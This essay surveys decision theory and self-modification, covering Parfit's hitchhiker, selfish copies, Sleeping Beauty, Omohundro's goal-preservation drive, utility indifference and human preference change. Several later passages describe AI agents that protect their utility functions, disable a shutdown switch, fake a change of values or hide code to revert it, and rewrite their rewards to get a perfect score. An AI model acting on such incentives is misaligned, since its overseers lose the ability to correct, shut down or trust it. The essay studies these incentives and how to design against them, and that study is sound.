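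Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions that change with how a problem is told. They also mention that our intuitions may instead differ because a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. This fits Perplexed's account well. The agent with the boxes has made no promise and owes the predictor nothing, so someone who pays the driver out of honesty or gratitude has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A selfish functional reasoner would treat the two cases alike.

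A promise to a dying friend is the opposite case. Suppose he asks you to look after his garden, nobody else hears you agree, and he has nothing to leave you. You gain nothing from his trust, but most people would probably still feel they ought to do it. This suggests that people dislike breaking promises even when no puzzle about prediction is involved, which is the sort of evidence Perplexed needed. Some people may also reason in a functional way. One commenter on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* thought it almost certain that evolution had changed both our values and our decision theory.

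### Is it rational for a selfish person to pay?

Finding out why people keep promises doesn't tell us what a selfish person should do. As in Newcomb's problem, the functional and causal reasoners have the same utilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the functional reasoner gets more of what they both want. They also argue that if it would be rational in the desert to bind yourself to pay, it is rational in town to act as if you had. Even a causal reasoner would sign a binding contract if the driver had one.

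Causal decision theorists reply that the driver rewards a disposition, and that a disposition can be worth having even if it leads to irrational acts. Once the hitchhiker is in town, she is safe whether she pays or not. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce have all argued along these lines about Newcomb's problem. A predictor could give money to people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose.

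Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while the driver, like Newcomb's predictor, cares only about what they will do. SilasBarta likewise listed honour, gratitude and fear of hell among the motives that would get a hitchhiker rescued. This shows that the driver isn't biased against any decision theory, but it doesn't fully answer the causal theorist, who compares the two options the hitchhiker has after the rescue. She has been rescued either way, and refusing to pay leaves her $1,000 richer.

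The disagreement is sharpest when a prediction fails. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts this 0.09% of the time. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so a functional reasoner refuses. The reasoner still refuses after being blackmailed, even knowing that the blackmailer made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. A causal theorist will say that this throws away $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the loss because the policy does better on average.

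Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational person may want to bind herself now against a choice that will be rational later. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a procedure rational only if it recommends its own use. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their view has been poorly received in academic philosophy. He refereed their paper for a journal and thinks their account is wrong.

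This dispute doesn't arise for the promise-keeper, because paying is the better option for her even after she reaches town. But the original problem is about a hitchhiker who wants only to live and to keep her money. Giving her a conscience doesn't show that causal decision theory would have served her well without one. A causal theorist therefore can't dismiss the problem as harmless just because decent people don't want to cheat the driver, though that may well be true.

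## May an agent or its designer ever rewrite the utility function?

A selfish hitchhiker who could give herself a conscience before the driver arrived would have an excellent reason to do so. Like the commuter who learned to love the train, she really would want something different afterwards. The objection leaves open whether she should change, and which preferences should decide this when her earlier and later selves disagree.

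### Selfish copies

Suppose a machine will copy a selfish woman tonight. Tomorrow two people with her memories and character, A and B, will wake up in rooms labelled A and B. A can then give up one chocolate so that B gets three. Tonight the woman hopes A will do it, because she has as much in common with one copy as with the other, and together they would gain two chocolates. But once A has read the label on her door, she knows that the three chocolates would go to someone else, so if she is selfish, she keeps hers.

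Under updateless decision theory, A should follow the policy that looked best before she read the letter, but which policy looked best depends on whose values we use to judge. In counterfactual mugging, the agent wants money just as much after the coin lands as before, so she only has to set aside what she has learned. A has new information too, but whom she cares about has also changed. If we judge policies by the original woman's utility function, A pays, but she then values B's chocolates as much as her own, which selfish people don't do.

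In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent.

- Her utility depends only on her own perceptions, as it does for the theoretical AI system AIXI.
- Her utility depends on the state of the world and never changes. From the start, it includes a detailed description of the person whose welfare counts.
- Her utility depends on the state of the world but changes as she learns. She starts out caring about everyone. Each time she observes something, she stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

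Under the first design, the woman expects tonight to have either A's perceptions or B's. If she gives them equal weight, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 chocolate to her. After A reads her letter, she can no longer expect B's perceptions, so paying would only lose her 1 chocolate. Under the third design, A stops caring about B when she reads the letter. Dai says that neither the first nor the third design is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with either one would want to replace it. The second design avoids the reversal because A pays if the description fits both copies, and if it fits only A, the original woman never wanted her to pay. But Dai thinks people can't be built this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

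One reader replied that a pointer would work in place of a description. A program can refer to whatever is stored at a certain position on the computer running it, so the same instruction will pick out different data on another machine. A baby's brain might similarly contain something like "me", so she could be selfish without knowing anything about herself. This is a good answer to how selfishness gets started, but it doesn't help with the copies, because "me" picks out A in A's brain and B in B's brain.

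### Should A freeze her values or rewind them?

Dai thinks an AI with the third design would judge that design by its current values, and would therefore turn itself into an agent of the second kind with those values permanently fixed. A person might instead think her values should never have changed, and try to restore an earlier version of them. Or she might leave them alone, perhaps because she doesn't want to make decisions in a way that feels alien to her. Dai does not know which is right, and leaves open that we may need some other decision theory with a concept of the self. The table shows what A would do in each case if she has the third design.

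| What A does about her values | Does she give up 1 so that B gains 3? | Does she give up 1 so that a stranger gains 3? | If a machine later copies A, will one new copy give up 1 so that the other gains 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them to keep changing | no | no | no |
| Freezes them now | no | no | yes |
| Rewinds them to last night | yes | no | yes |
| Rewinds them to before her first observation | yes | yes | yes |

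As Dai points out, somebody who rewinds all the way is no longer selfish.

Only the first row leaves A at odds with her future copies. The other three are all consistent from now on, so consistency is no reason to prefer one of them over another. By A's present values, freezing is best, because she gives up nothing today and it makes her future copies cooperate. By the original woman's values, A should rewind to last night. If we are advising A, the objection favours freezing, since rewinding would replace her preferences with ones that happen to suit updateless decision theory. But she might decide on reflection that reading a letter on a door was no reason to stop caring about B, in which case rewinding would correct a mistake about what she values.

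### How the answer depends on whom the copies care about

A gets nothing back for her chocolate. Suppose B has the same choice, so that each copy can give up one chocolate so the other gets three. Like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, they will decide the same way. A selfish copy who takes this link into account should give up her chocolate, and she doesn't have to change her values to do it.

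*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) builds a theory on links of this kind. An agent assumes a link between her own decision and other people's if the link would hold when all of them assumed it. She then maximizes expected utility given that link. Armstrong presents this as a version of updateless and functional decision theory for agents who may not know which of several copies they are.

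Its advice depends on how the copies feel about each other, as Armstrong shows with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to bed on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the chance of heads is a half or a third. Armstrong instead supposes that each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks what is the most she should pay for it.

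Call the price £x. After heads she loses x once, and after tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she adds up the gains of all her waking selves, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to about 67p. If she takes the average of her waking selves instead, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = 0.5 − x, and she should stop at 50p.

Selfish Beauties are harder because we have to decide what counts as the same self. Armstrong treats the two wakings as two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one, with equal chances, exists after heads. If Sleeping Beauty identifies with one particular body, she loses nothing when the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists, but she shares Snow White's loss if she identifies with anyone who has her psychology.

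| What she cares about | Expected gain from buying at £x | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The total for all her selves | 1 − 1.5x | 67p |
| The average for her selves | 0.5 − x | 50p |
| Herself, as a particular body | 0.5 − 0.75x | 67p |
| Herself, as whoever has her psychology | 0.5 − x | 50p |

Someone who thought the chance of tails was two thirds would pay up to 67p for one coupon, and someone who thought it was a half would pay up to 50p. So two Beauties who seem to disagree about the coin may instead care about different people. The second row also depends on whom she includes. If she averages over everyone alive and there is one other person in the world, she would pay up to 57p. With ten others she would pay up to 65p, and the figure approaches 67p as the population grows.

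The results for selfish agents depend on an extra principle, which requires the same choice in any two situations that offer the same possible linked decisions with the same utilities. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could reject it. Under his theory, a selfish A also doesn't have to give away her chocolate when B has nothing to offer in return. He says an agent can commit her future copies to a plan unless they will forget it or have different preferences, and selfish copies do have different preferences. If A cares about her copies, she gives the chocolate away.

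Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have reason to do so. This is true of the woman on the night before the copying, who would gladly make A count B as herself, but by the next morning A has no reason to make that change.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Most changes to an agent's utility function look bad by the agent's current values. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. One is to protect the utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants to play chess. It would resist an attempt to make it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The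 argument only requires the robot to compare the two futures by how much chess they contain, not to be attached to its utility function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and proves that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In the paper's model, an agent chooses both an action and its next utility function at every step, and the three kinds differ in how they evaluate the future.

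- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its current function, but predicts its own behaviour as if it could never change.
- A realistic agent uses its current function and predicts that its modified self will act on the modified one.

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always has the value 1. Suppose its current function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. The program wins 60% of its games with this function, but would win only 10% with the replacement. It gives each game nine tenths of the weight of the one before. Counting from the next game, playing on as usual is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6.

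| | Value of keeping its function | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that rewrites its utility function. It then gets a perfect score while playing terrible chess, much like the causal decision theorist who redefined success as leaving with $1,000. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might type the command by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function unchanged.

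According to the theorem, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will modify itself only in ways that keep its behavior optimal by its original utility function. For instance, it might rewrite its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that one optimal policy involves no self-modification, but he had not shown that the other optimal policies are harmless.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and that only the agent can alter its utility function. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend directly on whether it has modified itself, so nobody else may react to the change. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard so that it reports wins that never happened.

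Everitt and colleagues add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what its designers want, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. Dai expected the same step from his third kind of selfish agent. In both cases, the agent has a reason to freeze values that are due to change, whether or not the change would be an improvement.

### When an agent should change its own goals

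In practice, other agents often do react. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, that has to deal with other powerful agents. They argue that the AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to a better outcome as judged by its current one.

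Miller and his co-authors argue that changing the utility function can be part of the best behaviour by the current function, because other agents may be able to see it. They are answering the objection that an agent would never need to change its function, since it could keep the function and adopt whatever behaviour scores better by it. In their extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you, and destroy everything you value, unless you start wanting something else.

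Blackmail can give an agent a reason to change its own utility function. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and a blackmailer threatens to destroy 1,000 of them unless it gives him 100. The agent believes him, so it pays and loses 100. Before this happens, it could give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers and let everyone see the change. Most blackmailers would then leave it alone. If the probability that one still makes the threat and carries it out is p, the agent loses 1,000p paperclips on average. By its old values, the change is worth making if p is less than one in ten.

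If a blackmailer does turn up, the agent refuses and loses 1,000 paperclips when it could have lost 100. Its new values favor refusing, but its old values justified adopting them, because doing so was likely to save paperclips. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply here, because what the agent observes depends on its modification.

The functional reasoner in the last section also refused to pay a blackmailer, without any change in values. Miller and colleagues deliberately leave aside which decision theory a rational AGI would use. If blackmailers could read an agent's decision procedure as easily as its utility function, changing the procedure might protect the paperclips just as well, without giving the agent an aversion to blackmail that could misfire. Miller and colleagues note that blackmail is hard to define, and that an agent with a clumsy aversion to it might refuse to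 pay a barista who won't hand over a coffee for free.

In one odd example, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It openly changes its utility function so that it has a horror of green paperclips. Its enemies then make as many green paperclips as they can. The modified agent suffers terribly, but the original agent's only goal is met because the world contains more paperclips.

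Once an agent has new values, though, it will judge the next change by them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will go to war unless they adopt its values. The table gives example numbers for this case, where the shared utility function is the average of the two products.

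| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the original function | Score by the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Form the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fight the third AGI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Adopt its values | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

Joining the alliance is better by the paperclip maximizer's original utility function, and adopting the third AGI's values is then better by the shared function. The paperclip maximizer agrees to each change and ends up hating paperclips. To prevent this, it could have joined the alliance on the condition that it would never accept a further change that was worse by its original function. But a thumbtack maximizer has less reason to trust a partner who keeps such a condition, because the partner's fondness for thumbtacks might not last.

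The partner has other reasons to be suspicious. The agent would best serve its old values by pretending to have changed, or by hiding a program that would later change it back. After a genuine change, it would want to find and destroy any such program, even one it had written.

### Can a designer choose any function she likes?

A designer can give an agent whatever utility function she likes, including one chosen because it produces good behaviour, since the function doesn't have to describe preferences that already existed. But she wants the agent for some purpose of her own, and it can maximize its utility without serving that purpose. If she wants a machine that wins at chess and gives it a function that always has the value 1, the machine will get the maximum utility whatever moves it makes, but she will have failed to build what she wanted.

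The designer may also get the utility function wrong and want to correct it later, but the machine's tendency to protect its goals makes this harder. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives we don't fully know and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of trouble. The threat might not make the AI behave, because it could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent will by default resist being switched off if it understands that its goals would then go unfulfilled.

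Armstrong's remedy was to change the utility function so that the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. A LessWrong page also called *Utility indifference* sets out the formula. The agent has one utility function, X, for normal operation and another, Y, for after someone has pressed the switch. We add a term θ to Y, where

θ = (highest expected value of X) − (highest expected value of Y).

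Suppose a factory robot expects a score of 100 if it works all day, and 10 if someone presses the switch and it shuts down properly. The chance that someone will press the switch is ½. The robot can disable the switch, but doing so lowers its score by 5. Without the extra term θ, leaving the switch alone is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55 and disabling it is worth 95, so the robot disables it. Adding θ = 90 to the shutdown score makes shutdown worth 100 too. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 100 and disabling it is worth 95, so the robot leaves it alone.

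The designer makes this change purely for convenience, and the new function would be a bad description of anybody's values. She doesn't think a shutdown is as good as a full day's work, but she can still use the function because she judges it by whether it lets her stop the robot when she needs to. It has several defects by that standard, and according to the LessWrong page, Armstrong's report "did not solve it successfully".

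The term has to be exactly right. If the term were 95, shutdown would be worth 105, and the robot would have a reason to alarm people into pressing the switch. If it were 85, the robot would have a reason to stop them from pressing it.

Even a correct value of θ can go out of date. Suppose the robot's estimate of 100 for a day's work was an average, because it didn't yet know whether the factory had plenty of parts, which would make the work worth 190, or very few, which would make it worth 10. If θ stays at 90, shutdown is always worth 100. A robot that finds plenty of parts will then have an incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the switch, and one that finds few will have an incentive to get it pressed. The designer could have the robot recalculate θ whenever it learns something, but she would also have to specify that calculation correctly.

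Indifference is also a problem because the designer wanted a robot that would help her correct it, and an indifferent robot has no reason to preserve her ability to do so. If maintaining the switch reduces the robot's output by 1 unit, then maintaining it is worth 99 and letting it break is worth 100, so the robot lets it break. For the same reason, it won't make any effort to put a switch in another robot that it builds.

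### People whose preferences change

People can't edit their utility functions, but they make choices that they know may change what they want. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) discuss Anne, who is deciding whether to have a child. She would now rather keep travelling with her partner, but she thinks that if she had a baby, she would probably prefer to have settled down.

Unlike the paperclip maximizer, which only had to predict how many paperclips its later self would make, Anne cares how her life will feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't know this in advance. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes your core preferences. Anne can't assign a utility to being a parent, so she can't calculate whether to become one. Paul suggests that she ask instead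 whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like.

Others think Anne can find out enough. Richard Pettigrew would have her consult people who already have children. If 40% of them give parenthood a utility of 2 and 60% give it 4, she can use the average, 3.2. Paul replies that such statistics are too coarse to predict how Anne herself will feel. But Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about equally often whether or not the experience is transformative. That is some evidence against treating transformative choices as a special case, though it doesn't show that people predict their happiness well.

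An agent can sometimes choose without knowing how an outcome will feel. Reuter and Messerli describe someone who gives 40% of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood will feel like. Her partner does want one, and money counts equally for both options, so each gets half of money's weight, or 0.175. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, while not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

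Even if Anne could predict her new preferences perfectly, she would still have to decide how much they should count. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs gives the same answer as a realistic agent would: she should maximize expected utility according to her current preferences, so she should travel. She can do this without being callous about her future self, since she may already care how satisfied that self will be. But Strohmaier and Messerli think this answer goes wrong when present and future preferences really conflict. For example, Luke values his work and resents the thought that he will one day want to retire and go fishing, so he might save less money now to make sure that he can't.

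Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposes that Anne ask which preferences she would prefer to have. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and most of us would side with the second desire. This may only postpone Anne's problem, because motherhood could also change her preferences about her preferences.

Pettigrew treats Anne's past, present and future selves as a group whose utilities she should average. Selves more closely connected to her present self, for example through shared memories and values, get more weight. In an illustration from Strohmaier and Messerli, her past self gets a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3.

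| | Past Anne | Present Anne | Future Anne | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling down with a child | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Travelling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

So she should travel, but only because her present self has more than half the weight. If a second possible future Anne gives settling down a utility of 5, and the two future Annes split the future's weight equally, the utility of settling down rises to 1.85 and she should settle down instead.

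These numbers mean something only if all of Anne's selves use the same scale. If we multiply future Anne's utilities in the table by ten, they represent the same preferences, but the scores become 6.8 for settling down and 4.3 for travelling. Pettigrew thinks a person's selves are similar enough for her to compare their utilities. That similarity is more plausible for Anne next year than for Anne in thirty years.

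Averaging also gives Anne some of the hedonistic chess program's motives. Suppose a pill would make her future self assign a utility of 100 to whatever happened. With a weight of 0.3, that self would add 30 to the average for taking the pill, far more than the difference between travelling and settling down in the table. Pettigrew could say that someone delighted by everything shares few of Anne's values and should get much less weight. But even with a weight of 0.01, that self would add 1, which is still more than that difference.
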